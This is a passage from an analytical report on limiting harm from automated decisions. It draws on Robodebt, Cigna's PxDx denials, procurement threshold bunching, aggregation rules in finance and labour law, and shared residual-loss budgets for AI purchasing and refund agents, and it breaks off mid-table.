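Under Robodebt, a cap of A$5,000 on each debt would have let the average debt through. A cap of A$500 would probably have sent most of the debts to staff, who would have needed about 20 years to review them at the old rate. The government would then have had to abandon the scheme, hire many more people, or let staff approve debts without reading them. A limit on the total might not have helped either. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so officials who based the limit on the budget would have seen A$1.763 billion in debts as a success.

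A limit on the number of people each debt notice could affect would not have stopped any notices, because each concerned one person. If the limit had instead applied to the decision to use averaging, it would have been exceeded at once, since LSJ reports that the measure was meant for more than 850,000 cases. But an approval threshold only sends a decision to a person, and Australia's Cabinet had approved the measure. The proposal Cabinet saw did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. A headcount limit would have helped only if approval had required evidence, such as a comparison of 200 randomly chosen debts with payslips from the people concerned.

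A person with an unexpected debt could not easily tell from their own case whether the software, the tax office or an employer had made the mistake. Some letters gave no contact number and did not explain how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were years old. The government's records did not distinguish people who couldn't find them from people who owed the money.

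Some people appealed, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission later recommended that the benefits agency tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raised significant legal issues. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level decisions on social security so that other people could find them.

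Late detection explains only part of what happened. In late 2014, before the scheme began, the social services department's lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and about 81% of the reviews came after that. Better detection of patterns in complaints would have made little difference to officials who already had legal advice against the method.

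The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It estimated that setting up, running and winding back the scheme cost A$971 million, according to a passage read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The scheme collected less than that, and the government then had to refund the money collected through averaging.

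A settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million in compensation. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The Commission then published thousands of documents, which led two victims to try to reopen the settlement. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

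In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. It also extended compensation to people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to that death. Most eligible claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove a larger loss. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for the larger claims are expected to start in mid-2028, almost 13 years after the scheme began.

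### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, built a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The system marks a claim for refusal if the test or treatment isn't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor signs off. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign off on 50.

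The tests and treatments on the list typically cost a few hundred dollars each. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test, which confirmed that the patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a vitamin D deficiency, because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. At the rate of early 2022, Cigna's doctors would have refused about a million claims through PxDx in seven months.

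Before PxDx, processing a refusal could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim without looking at it was often cheaper. The retailer follows the same reasoning when it lets its agent pay refunds below $500 without a review. PxDx made refusals very cheap, so Cigna could refuse many of the small claims it had been paying, still without examining them closely, and leave the patient with the bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, and it added the test.

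Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, it argues that PxDx speeds up the approval of necessary care and sends doubtful claims to doctors, who look at the procedure, the diagnosis and the coverage policy. It says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate, and that its letters gave the reasons for each refusal and explained how to appeal. Cigna also told ProPublica that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

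Nobody has published the share of PxDx refusals that were wrong. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that it simply gave Cigna a cheap way to identify claims it had a right to refuse. If the documents are accurate, they show that each refusal received very little attention, but not that most refusals were wrong.

A limit on money paid out would not have applied to refusals, and a $500 cap on refusals would have missed most of these claims. Lowering the cap to $50 would have sent them to a person, but a doctor already signed every refusal, so PxDx formally made no automated decisions. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim is unlikely to do better than the volunteers whom Hossain and colleagues gave only a short description, who took about 16 seconds and still missed most of the unsafe actions.

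A limit of 50 people per command would have allowed the batches that the former doctor described. If adding the nerve test to the list had counted as one decision, the estimated 17,800 refusals a year would have exceeded almost any limit, but Cigna had made that estimate itself and still added the test. A daily limit on the claims each reviewer could refuse would have been more useful. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day, which would take 50 hours a day at one minute per claim.

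Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified terms in their health plans that entitled them to the money. The judge let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News quotes the judge's reasoning that it would conflict with the plan's plain language if a medical director merely "pushes the button".

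Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the two plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Cigna would have until 11 January 2027 to respond under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has not decided whether the refusals were lawful.

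### Why small errors go unreported

People usually appeal against a decision only if the amount at stake justifies the effort. Let v be that amount, k the cost of appealing in time and trouble, and q the chance of winning. An appeal is worthwhile if

v > k / q

Suppose a customer of the online retailer would need four hours to appeal, values an hour at $40, and expects a 50% chance of success. The appeal is worthwhile only for amounts above $320. If the retailer's employees review refusals only above $200, a wrong refusal of $150 gets neither a review nor an appeal.

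Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Appeals are also uncommon in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care under these plans in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the refusals that weren't appealed may be much lower than 80%. But even if it was only 20%, more than 560,000 wrong refusals went unchallenged.

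People may also stay silent when the stake is large. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed when it cut off their rehabilitation care, which can cost far more than a blood test. Robodebts averaged A$4,070, and the government notified eligible people about the new settlement, yet The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, fewer than three in ten of the people with unlawful debts. Illness, confusing letters and lost payslips all raise k. People who don't realise the decision was wrong will put q close to zero.

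In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) write that people find it hard to compare their results with other people's when software tailors each one, and that a small error in shared rules can affect a large part of the population. They conclude that laws that depend on victims noticing a harm and complaining are not enough, and that regulators also need to prevent harm in advance.

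A fault lasts longer when fewer people complain. Suppose the retailer investigates a fault after 20 complaints about it. If a fraction *a* of affected customers complain, the fault will have affected 20 / *a* customers by the time the investigation starts. The complaint rates below are invented, and are lower when less is at stake.

| Loss per customer | Share who complain | Customers affected by the 20th complaint | Total loss |
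|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 20% | 100 | $40,000 |
| $200 | 5% | 400 | $80,000 |
| $50 | 1% | 2,000 | $100,000 |
| $5 | 0.05% | 40,000 | $200,000 |

The smallest error causes the largest total loss here because, as errors get smaller, the complaint rate falls faster than the amount at stake. In the bound c · λ · T, a lower cap reduces c, the most that one decision can lose, but may increase T, the time before someone stops the fault.

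Even so, a fault can be found when only a small share of people complain. By Cigna's own estimate, 300,000 refusals would lead to about 15,000 appeals, enough to reveal a pattern if someone sorts them by test and by reason. The organisation also needs a motive to look. Knight had one because it was losing its own money, but an insurer keeps the money when a patient doesn't appeal, and so does a retailer that wrongly refuses a refund. The retailer could have someone outside the refunds team check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. For government decisions, the Royal Commission recommended making the rules of automated systems available to independent experts and considering a body with the power to audit those systems.

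### When the same person loses repeatedly

Small losses can also build up for one person when several organisations use similar software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models the effects of a shared algorithm on firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm may do better by switching to the algorithm if it is more accurate than the firm's own judgement. But when all the firms switch, they make the same mistakes, and they can hire worse candidates overall than if each had judged for itself.

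Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues looked at the applicants' side in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They used the term *outcome homogenization* for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Their measure compares two rates:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the failures were independent

Suppose 100,000 customers each have a legitimate claim at three shops, and each shop's agent wrongly refuses 5% of them. The agents make 15,000 wrong refusals in total. If their errors are independent, about 12 or 13 customers lose all three claims. If all three agents wrongly refuse the same customers, 5,000 customers lose all three, about 400 times as many. At $90 a claim, each of those customers loses $270, but each shop sees only its own $90 refusal.

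In tests on standard datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so a check that compares average results between racial groups, for example, could miss much of it. Results were mixed when systems shared a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks), and they depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

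Newer research suggests that better models may not solve the problem. The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues (2025) produced the same kind of repeated rejection. More capable models behaved more alike in both that study and one by Ross and colleagues (2026). Neither study followed real people through real decisions, so the size of the effect outside simulations is uncertain. Some of the agreement is also justified, since three shops should all refuse the same fraudster.

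### Parfit on small effects

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that effects too small to matter individually can matter together. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer causes one victim severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that increases every victim's pain by a thousandth of that amount. No victim can notice the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause every victim the same severe pain as before.

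Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. His example resembles the case of the customer whom several shops refuse, because many small effects fall on the same person. In Robodebt, each debt fell mainly on a different person and was large enough to notice, so adding up the effects on each person is enough to establish the harm.

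Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances when an act could affect very many people or when people take the same chance many times. If each decision has a one-in-10,000 risk of wrongly closing a customer's account, 2 million decisions would wrongly close about 200 accounts, even though the risk in a single decision may seem negligible. A per-decision cap doesn't account for the other decisions, so it makes such risks easy to ignore.

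### Small benefits add up too

If small harms count together, small benefits must as well. Cigna expected to save $2.4 million a year on the nerve test, or about 13 cents for each of the roughly 18 million people its plans cover, if Cigna passed on all the savings. By Parfit's reasoning, nobody may dismiss those 13 cents just because they are small. If the patients had to pay for the tests themselves, they lost about as much as everyone else gained, so adding up the money doesn't establish that Cigna did anything wrong. The same objection applies to headcount limits because they delay helpful decisions as well as harmful ones. A limit of 50 people would hold up a justified refund to 3,000 lamp buyers.

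Losing $135 probably hurts one patient more than gaining 13 cents helps each of a thousand others, but that argument would also justify paying for tests that do no good. It matters most whether the refusals were correct, which can't be determined from the amount of money or the number of people.

That is a good reason not to treat a large headcount as proof of harm, but there is still a case for a limit that triggers a check. Checking a rule on a sample costs about the same however many people the rule affects, so the cost per person falls as the number rises. At $300 each, full reviews of 200 nerve-test claims would have cost Cigna $60,000, or 2.5% of the first year's expected saving. The reviews would also have let Cigna estimate how many of the 17,800 refusals were wrong.

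## How do older rules deal with amounts kept or split below a limit?

People who know a limit often keep their requests just under it. A customer who knows that the retailer's agent pays up to $500 immediately might claim $495 for a damaged table that cost $530, rather than wait for an employee. Someone else might split one large request into several small ones. Laws on cash, card payments, layoffs and computer failures deal with this by adding small items together, and auditors leave a margin for small errors they haven't found.

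The best data on how people respond to a limit comes from government purchasing, where officials must follow a stricter procedure above a set value and the records are public.

### Purchases just below the limit

Colombia has two such limits. Below the lower one, a public body can invite offers for five days and take the cheapest. Between the two, it usually runs a longer competition, and above the upper one, the default is an open tender. The limits depend on the body's budget. In 2024, they were COP 36.4 million (about US$9,000) and COP 364 million for the smallest bodies. The officials who make a purchase also estimate its value, and their estimate determines the procedure.

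Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, examined about 512,000 competitive purchases made between 2015 and 2026. They fitted a smooth curve to the purchases further from each limit to estimate how many would have fallen close to it if the limit had no effect. Just below the lower limit, they found 49,631 more purchases than the curve predicted, which was 86% of purchases in the last 5% before the limit. Just below the upper limit, they found 3,157 more, or 63%.

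Officials also like round numbers, so a cluster alone doesn't prove that a limit caused it. But Colombia's limits rise every January with the minimum wage, and the clusters moved with them. The researchers found no clusters at the previous year's limits. They also found no cluster of consulting contracts at the upper limit, which doesn't affect how officials award those contracts. In Chile, a cluster disappeared after the government abolished the limit above it in 2024.

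In Colombia, purchases that officials had kept below the upper limit attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for purchases just above it. Their winning bids were 4.6% below the estimated value, while those just above the limit were 8.7% below, a difference worth about COP 84 billion (roughly US$20 million) over the period. At the lower limit, the number of bidders hardly changed, but 29% of the purchases kept below it went to a supplier the purchasing body used regularly, compared with 19% just above it. Officials chose which purchases to keep below the limits, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference the simpler procedure caused.

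Colombian law lets a public body increase a contract by up to half its original value, and 46% of the contracts clustered below the upper limit later rose above it. The retailer would have the same problem if its agent paid a customer $480 and then added $60 for delivery a week later. The software would need to check the new total of $540 against the cap, as Coinbase does when an agent edits an order.

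Studies of other countries disagree about how much harm is done when officials keep contracts below a limit. Tas (2019) analysed purchasing data from the European Union and found that 10–13% of the authorities examined were very likely to be keeping their estimates just below the limits. Where an authority was likely to be doing this, prices for contracts below the limits were 18–28% higher on average. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that giving Hungarian officials more freedom below a limit raised prices and led them to choose less productive contractors. But Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that US federal contracts performed worse when they received more scrutiny, and that the extra rules discouraged some purchases altogether. Avoiding the more demanding procedure may therefore do little harm where that procedure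 doesn't improve results much.

### Evasion or less paperwork?

An official might keep a purchase below a limit to favour a friend's company or to complete it before the end of the year. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied more than 120,000 contracts of Colombia's national bodies and found signs of the second motive. The simplest procedure takes about two weeks, while an open tender takes about nine. Contracts clustered at the lower limit almost twice as strongly in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, which suggests that officials were hurrying to spend their budgets. They found almost no harm at that limit. The number of bidders and the share of repeat winners did not change, and the government paid less because officials had reduced the value of what they bought.

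Reducing a purchase to stay below a limit and splitting it show up differently in the data. If officials reduce purchases that would have been slightly above the limit, the number of contracts stays the same, and the extra contracts below the limit match a gap just above it. If officials split purchases, the number of contracts rises, and the contracts they replace may have been far above the limit. In Colombia, splitting a contract to avoid a limit is illegal, but reducing it is not.

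To measure the gap, Ivars and Olave Cruz compared bodies with similar budgets that faced different limits. At the lower limit, the excess was 60% of the comparison group's contracts and the gap was 57%, so most officials seem to have reduced their purchases. At the upper limit, the excess was 27% and the gap was 48%, which could mean that officials split some large purchases and abandoned others.

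By contrast, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, whose data also include local governments, found that the gap above the lower limit accounted for only 31% of the excess, so most of the extra purchases came from elsewhere. To check for splitting, they looked for other small purchases of similar products by the same body within 45 days. The clustered purchases were no more likely than others to have such a companion, and only 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier. Splitting therefore seems to explain little of the excess, although a search like this finds only the more obvious cases. Officials may also have moved purchases from other procedures into the simplest one.

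Who wins the contracts is better evidence of motive. After a Czech reform let officials choose which companies could compete for contracts below certain limits, Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of procurement contracts*, found that manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to companies whose owners could stay anonymous, which a wish to save paperwork wouldn't explain. Which officials will manipulate contracts is harder to predict. In Colombia, elected local governments kept more purchases just below the lower limit than national agencies run by appointed officials did. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found the reverse in Italy, where only administrations led by appointed officials manipulated contract values.

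None of these methods can identify which purchases officials manipulated. Even just below Colombia's lower limit, about one purchase in seven would have been that size without manipulation. A cluster just below a limit is therefore a good reason to audit the decisions in it, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

The retailer could test its own records in the same way. Suppose refunds between $475 and $500 rise from 10 a day to 40. The retailer could lower the cap to $450 for a month and see whether the cluster moves to just below the new cap. It could also check whether refunds just above $500 have fallen by about 30 a day. If they have, customers are probably accepting a little less in return for quicker payment, which saves the retailer money. If they haven't, the extra refunds may come from customers who exaggerate smaller losses or split larger ones, and an employee should read a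 sample.

### Five rules for small items

A rule that adds small items together needs a *window* (the period it covers), a *linking key* (what items must have in common to count together), and a *consequence* (what happens when the total passes the limit). The five rules below use very different windows and keys.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), several transactions count as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person, and if the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Two $6,000 deposits by the same customer on the same business day therefore count as one $12,000 deposit. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day. The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats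 all of a bank's branches in the country as one institution, so the two deposits are added together even if they are made in different towns.

It isn't always obvious whose money it is. Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions* describes a 1992 decision by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, about employees who cash their pay cheques at the same bank on the same day. If 20 employees each cash a cheque for $1,200, the bank pays out $24,000 from one employer's account but doesn't have to file a report, because each employee is acting separately. If the rule had added up the cheques by employer's account, the bank would have had to report ordinary wages.

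A one-day total can't catch every case, so US law also prohibits *structuring*, which means arranging transactions to evade a report. The offence can involve any amount, over one or more days and at one or more banks, even if the person earned the money legally. The penalty can be up to five years in prison. Establishing someone's purpose takes an investigation, whereas software can calculate a total instantly. Purpose would also be a poor test for the refund agent, because an agent may split a task into several payments without aiming to avoid a limit, and its operator may be unable to establish why.

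When a customer passes $10,000, the bank files a report but still hands over the money. Banks filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, according to a letter from US lawmakers described by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cited the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, as finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of them. The reports may still deter criminals, and investigators can't know in advance which ones they will need, but every bank bears the cost of filing them.

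Inflation has made the rule much stricter, because the limit has stayed at $10,000 for more than 50 years. That sum today would have been worth about $1,200 in 1970, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). A Senate bill would raise the limit to $30,000. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements (Hill, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, 2026).

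FinCEN has lowered the reporting limit for some businesses near the Mexican border. Until 1 March 2027, cheque cashers, currency exchanges and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be staying below $1,000. A lower limit covers smaller sums, but people can still try to avoid reports by staying under it.

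**Card payments.** EU law requires *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments, a check of the payer's identity in two independent ways, such as a card and a PIN. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a bank skip the check for a contactless payment of up to €50. The bank must also limit the payments made since the last check to either €150 in total or five payments. For online payments, the limits are €30 per payment and either €100 in total or five payments.

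The window here runs from one PIN entry to the next, whether that takes an hour or a month. A thief with a stolen card can therefore make only a few payments before needing the PIN, however slowly the thief spends. The linking key is the card, so someone with two cards has two separate counts.

Whether a limit on total spending is stricter than a limit on the number of payments depends on the size of the payments. Until March 2026, Britain's limits were £100 for each payment and either £300 in total or five payments. A customer buying £3 coffees would reach five payments after spending £15, but would have to buy 100 coffees to reach £300. A customer making £100 payments would reach the £300 limit after three, while the five-payment limit would allow £500.

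Entering a PIN takes only a few seconds, so banks can ask for one often. The retailer's reviews cost $8 each, so it can't set its limits nearly as low. But it could add a cheaper step before a full review, such as asking a customer for a photograph once several small claims add up to $200.

Britain has removed all three figures from its rules. Since 19 March 2026, a bank may skip the check for any contactless payment that it reasonably identifies as low risk. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) explains that this lets banks respond to inflation, new technology and changes in how customers behave. Banks may still set their own limits, and the FCA considers limits on single payments, totals and counts a clear and effective way to identify low-risk payments. It also advises banks to consider letting customers set personal limits, though fewer than 1% of customers who already have that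 option use it.

Of the members of the public who responded to the consultation, 84% opposed the change, many because they feared more fraud. The FCA replied that banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, so they have a financial reason to prevent them. It also expected most banks to keep their existing limits for now, and still expected this when the change took effect, according to Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments FCA updates payments services approach document* (2026).

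The FCA's argument makes sense when the organisation that sets the limit also bears the loss. The retailer bears the loss from mistaken refunds but not from wrongly refused ones.

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act is a rare example of a law that adds up people instead of money. It generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so that workers have time to look for other jobs. A layoff normally qualifies if at least 500 people lose their jobs at one site within 30 days, or if at least 50 do and they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. These thresholds determine when notice is required but don't limit how many people an employer may lay off.

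An employer could otherwise avoid giving notice by dismissing people in smaller groups, so the Act also adds up layoffs within any 90-day period. Suppose a factory with 120 workers dismisses 30 in March and 25 in May. Neither group reaches 50, but together they total 55 people, or 46% of the workforce. The Act treats them as one mass layoff unless the employer can show that the dismissals resulted from separate and distinct actions and causes and weren't an attempt to evade the law. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

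The most useful part of this rule is the burden of proof. The Act assumes the March and May layoffs are connected unless the employer proves otherwise, because the employer knows whether they came from the same budget cut and a dismissed worker can't easily find out. The cash rule is less strict, since a bank has to add transactions together only if it knows they are for the same person. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the guidance for US bank examiners, repeats that condition.

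The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents to their regulator. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, an incident is usually major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of several thresholds, which include 10% of the clients who use the service and €100,000 in costs and losses.

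Smaller incidents count as one major incident if at least two happen within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident. Suppose the same faulty update interrupts a bank's payment service three times in four months. Each failure affects a different 4% of clients, costs €40,000 and passes no other threshold. The bank wouldn't have to report any of them alone, but together they affect 12% of clients and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them as one major incident. Most firms have to check for such patterns every month.

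DORA's linking key comes closest to addressing correlated errors because it groups failures by cause, regardless of whom they affected. But someone has to investigate each failure well enough to recognise the cause. The word "apparent" helps, since a firm can't wait for certainty before adding two failures together. A firm that investigates carelessly may still record the same fault under different names and never report it.

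Auditors have to allow for small errors that they never find. They first set an overall *materiality*, the size of error in a company's accounts that could reasonably influence the people who rely on them. The international auditing standard ISA 320 then requires them to plan the detailed work using a lower figure, called *performance materiality*, so that undetected and uncorrected errors are unlikely to add up to more than the overall figure.

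Suppose an auditor sets overall materiality at $1 million and performance materiality at $700,000. The auditor plans tests thorough enough to find errors of about $700,000, which leaves a $300,000 margin for errors the tests miss. ISA 320 doesn't prescribe a percentage, but auditors often choose 50–75% of the overall figure. They choose a lower percentage, which requires more testing, if they expect more errors, for example because the company made many the year before.

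The retailer could use the same idea for the mistakes it finds in its samples. If it can tolerate $40,000 of mistaken refunds a month, it should stop the agent before employees have confirmed that much, perhaps at $25,000, because there are probably other mistakes that nobody has found. The margin depends on how many mistakes the checks miss. If reviewers catch only 40% of planted mistakes, the retailer should stop the agent at about $16,000.

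| Rule | Window | What links the items | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | One business day | The same person | The bank files a report |
| EU contactless payments | Since the last identity check | The same card | The customer enters a PIN |
| WARN Act | 90 days | The same employer and site, unless the causes were separate | The employer must give 60 days' notice |
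| DORA | Six months | The same apparent root cause | The firm reports a major incident |
| ISA 320 | The period the accounts cover | The same set of accounts | The auditor does more work or asks for corrections |

### Choosing what links the items

A person's name or card number is already in the record, so software can add up the items before the next payment goes out. The cause of a mistake usually isn't in the record, so someone has to work it out, and by then several payments have gone through. The employer and site are also easy to record, but a large employer may dismiss people at one site for unrelated reasons, which is why the WARN Act lets employers argue that the layoffs were separate.

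The refund agent could use both a customer key and a cause key. For example, the retailer could refer a refund to an employee if it would bring the 30-day total above $500 for one customer or above $5,000 for one fault in one product.

| What happens | Same customer, $500 | Same product and fault, $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One customer asks for $300 on each of three faulty chairs, in separate requests | Stops the second request | Misses it, because the total is only $900 |
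| 3,000 customers ask for $45 because a lamp has the wrong plug | Misses it, because each customer gets $45 | Stops the 112th request |
| The agent misreads the returns policy and overpays customers for many different products | Misses most of it | Misses most of it, because the refunds don't share a product |
| A family furnishing a new house returns $900 of goods for good reasons | Stops a legitimate request | Allows it |
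| A popular coat comes in confusing sizes, and many customers return it | Allows it | Stops legitimate requests |

The customer key works well against dishonest customers and mistakes that repeatedly affect the same person, if the retailer can identify its customers. It has the same weakness as the cash rule, because one person with two accounts is counted as two people. Linking accounts by delivery address would help, but it would also treat flatmates, or everyone in a student hall, as one customer.

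The cause key, which groups refunds for the same product and fault, suits product faults. It would let the agent pay 111 lamp refunds, worth $4,995, before an employee saw the pattern. The employee could then make one decision for all the remaining buyers, so a single $8 review could settle $130,000 of refunds. But the product and fault are only a substitute for the real cause. When the agent misreads the returns policy, the software records nothing that links the resulting refunds. The retailer would have to find that problem from a random sample or an unusual rise in the daily total.

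The retailer should take the product number from the order itself, not from the agent's description of the complaint. If the agent labels each fault, it might call the lamp's plug "wrong part" in one case and "electrical fault" in another, and the totals would stay below $5,000 for much longer. The retailer could also copy the WARN Act and add up all refunds for one product unless an employee records that the faults were separate. This would produce more false alarms, such as the coat, but an employee could clear each one for the whole product at once.

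Choosing the length of the window involves a similar trade-off. The cash rule's single day keeps unrelated transactions apart but can miss a pattern that takes a week to appear. DORA's six months catches slow faults but requires firms to keep better records. People who know a window's dates can also time their actions around them. Colombia bans most direct contracting, in which officials pick a supplier without a competition, for about four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that officials signed about three times as many direct contracts as usual in the two weeks before the ban began. This is another reason for the retailer to use a rolling 30 days, not a calendar month, for its customer totals.

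## Does a shared budget for AI agents solve the problem?

A shared budget can stop many small decisions from adding up to a large loss, but only if the software puts a realistic price on each decision. The simplest kind of budget uses face value. Aldridge and Krawciw add a rolling ceiling, K(s), to the ceiling they place on single actions:

Σ v(a) ≤ K(s), summed over all actions a between t − Δ and t

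As before, v(a) is the value of an action by agent s. The window has length Δ and ends at the current time, t. For the retailer's daily limit, K(s) is $40,000 and Δ is 24 hours.

Suppose the agent has paid out $39,900 and a customer asks for $200. Coinbase's controls would refuse an order that exceeded the limit but still accept a smaller one. Under Aldridge and Krawciw's rule, a breach halts everything the agent does alone until the company has reviewed the policy behind it, so an employee would have to handle even the next $10 refund. That makes sense if a fault caused the spending, because the next refund is probably wrong too. But a rush of legitimate refund requests after Christmas would also trigger the halt, leaving the retailer's three reviewers with far more requests than they can read.

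Aldridge and Krawciw also propose monitoring the total across all agents that share a model, because one update from the supplier could change how every copy behaves. They haven't tested the rolling ceiling. Their main analogy is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet on AI infrastructure shares. When those shares fell in July 2026, the fund had to sell its whole portfolio of public shares at a discount, and its reported assets dropped from $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks. But people chose those positions, and borrowing magnified the losses. The case illustrates the danger of an unchecked total, but it doesn't show that a rolling ceiling would work for a refund agent.

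K(s) also counts face value, so an order the company can cancel for free uses up as much of K(s) as a signed contract for the same amount.

### Pricing by residual loss

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems propose charging each action for its *residual loss*, which is what stays lost after refunds, reversals and other recovery. Nobody knows that figure in advance, so they use a cautious estimate, an amount that the loss will stay within 95% of the time. In their simulation, a company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average but sometimes much less, so the cautious estimate of the loss is 52%. A $15,000 purchase therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss is $3,750.

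The software keeps a separate account, or ledger, for the agent, for the workflow it belongs to and for the company that owns it (the "tenant"). Each purchase then goes through up to three steps:

- **Reserve.** Before the agent acts, the software checks that all three ledgers can cover the charge. If they can, it sets the money aside in all of them at once. If any ledger falls short, it refuses the purchase.
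- **Confirm.** When the purchase goes through, the software records the reserved amount as spent.
- **Cancel.** If the agent drops the purchase, or the company recovers its money, the software returns the amount to the ledgers.

Suppose an agent has $30,000 left in its budget, its workflow has $20,000 and the company has $5,000. The software blocks a $15,000 purchase because it exceeds the company's remaining budget. A limit on the agent alone would have allowed the purchase.

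The agent can't decide how much of the budget its actions use. The software sets the amount by looking up the type of action in a registry, using evidence such as which tool the agent called. For an unfamiliar action, it deducts the largest amount that might apply. A person can approve an action that exceeds the budget, but the software records it against a separate allowance, so the exception doesn't increase the ordinary budget.

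### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a trading day of 1,000 time steps in which 50 agents each buy supplies for one product line. Each purchase is capped at $50,000, and each agent can buy only so often. A typical purchase is about $15,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of residual loss over the day. For most of the day the agents buy independently. Then an alert about a supplier's prices gives them all a reason to buy, and for 50 steps each agent is 100 times as likely to propose a purchase. On average, the agents make about 125 proposals in those 50 steps, compared with about 24 in the rest of the day.

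With only the limits on each agent, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, even though every purchase was within its cap. The average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or $600,000. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance. Adding more agents made the difference much larger, because the company's tolerance stayed at $250,000:

| Number of agents | Average loss with limits on each agent only | Average loss with a shared budget |
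|---|---|---|
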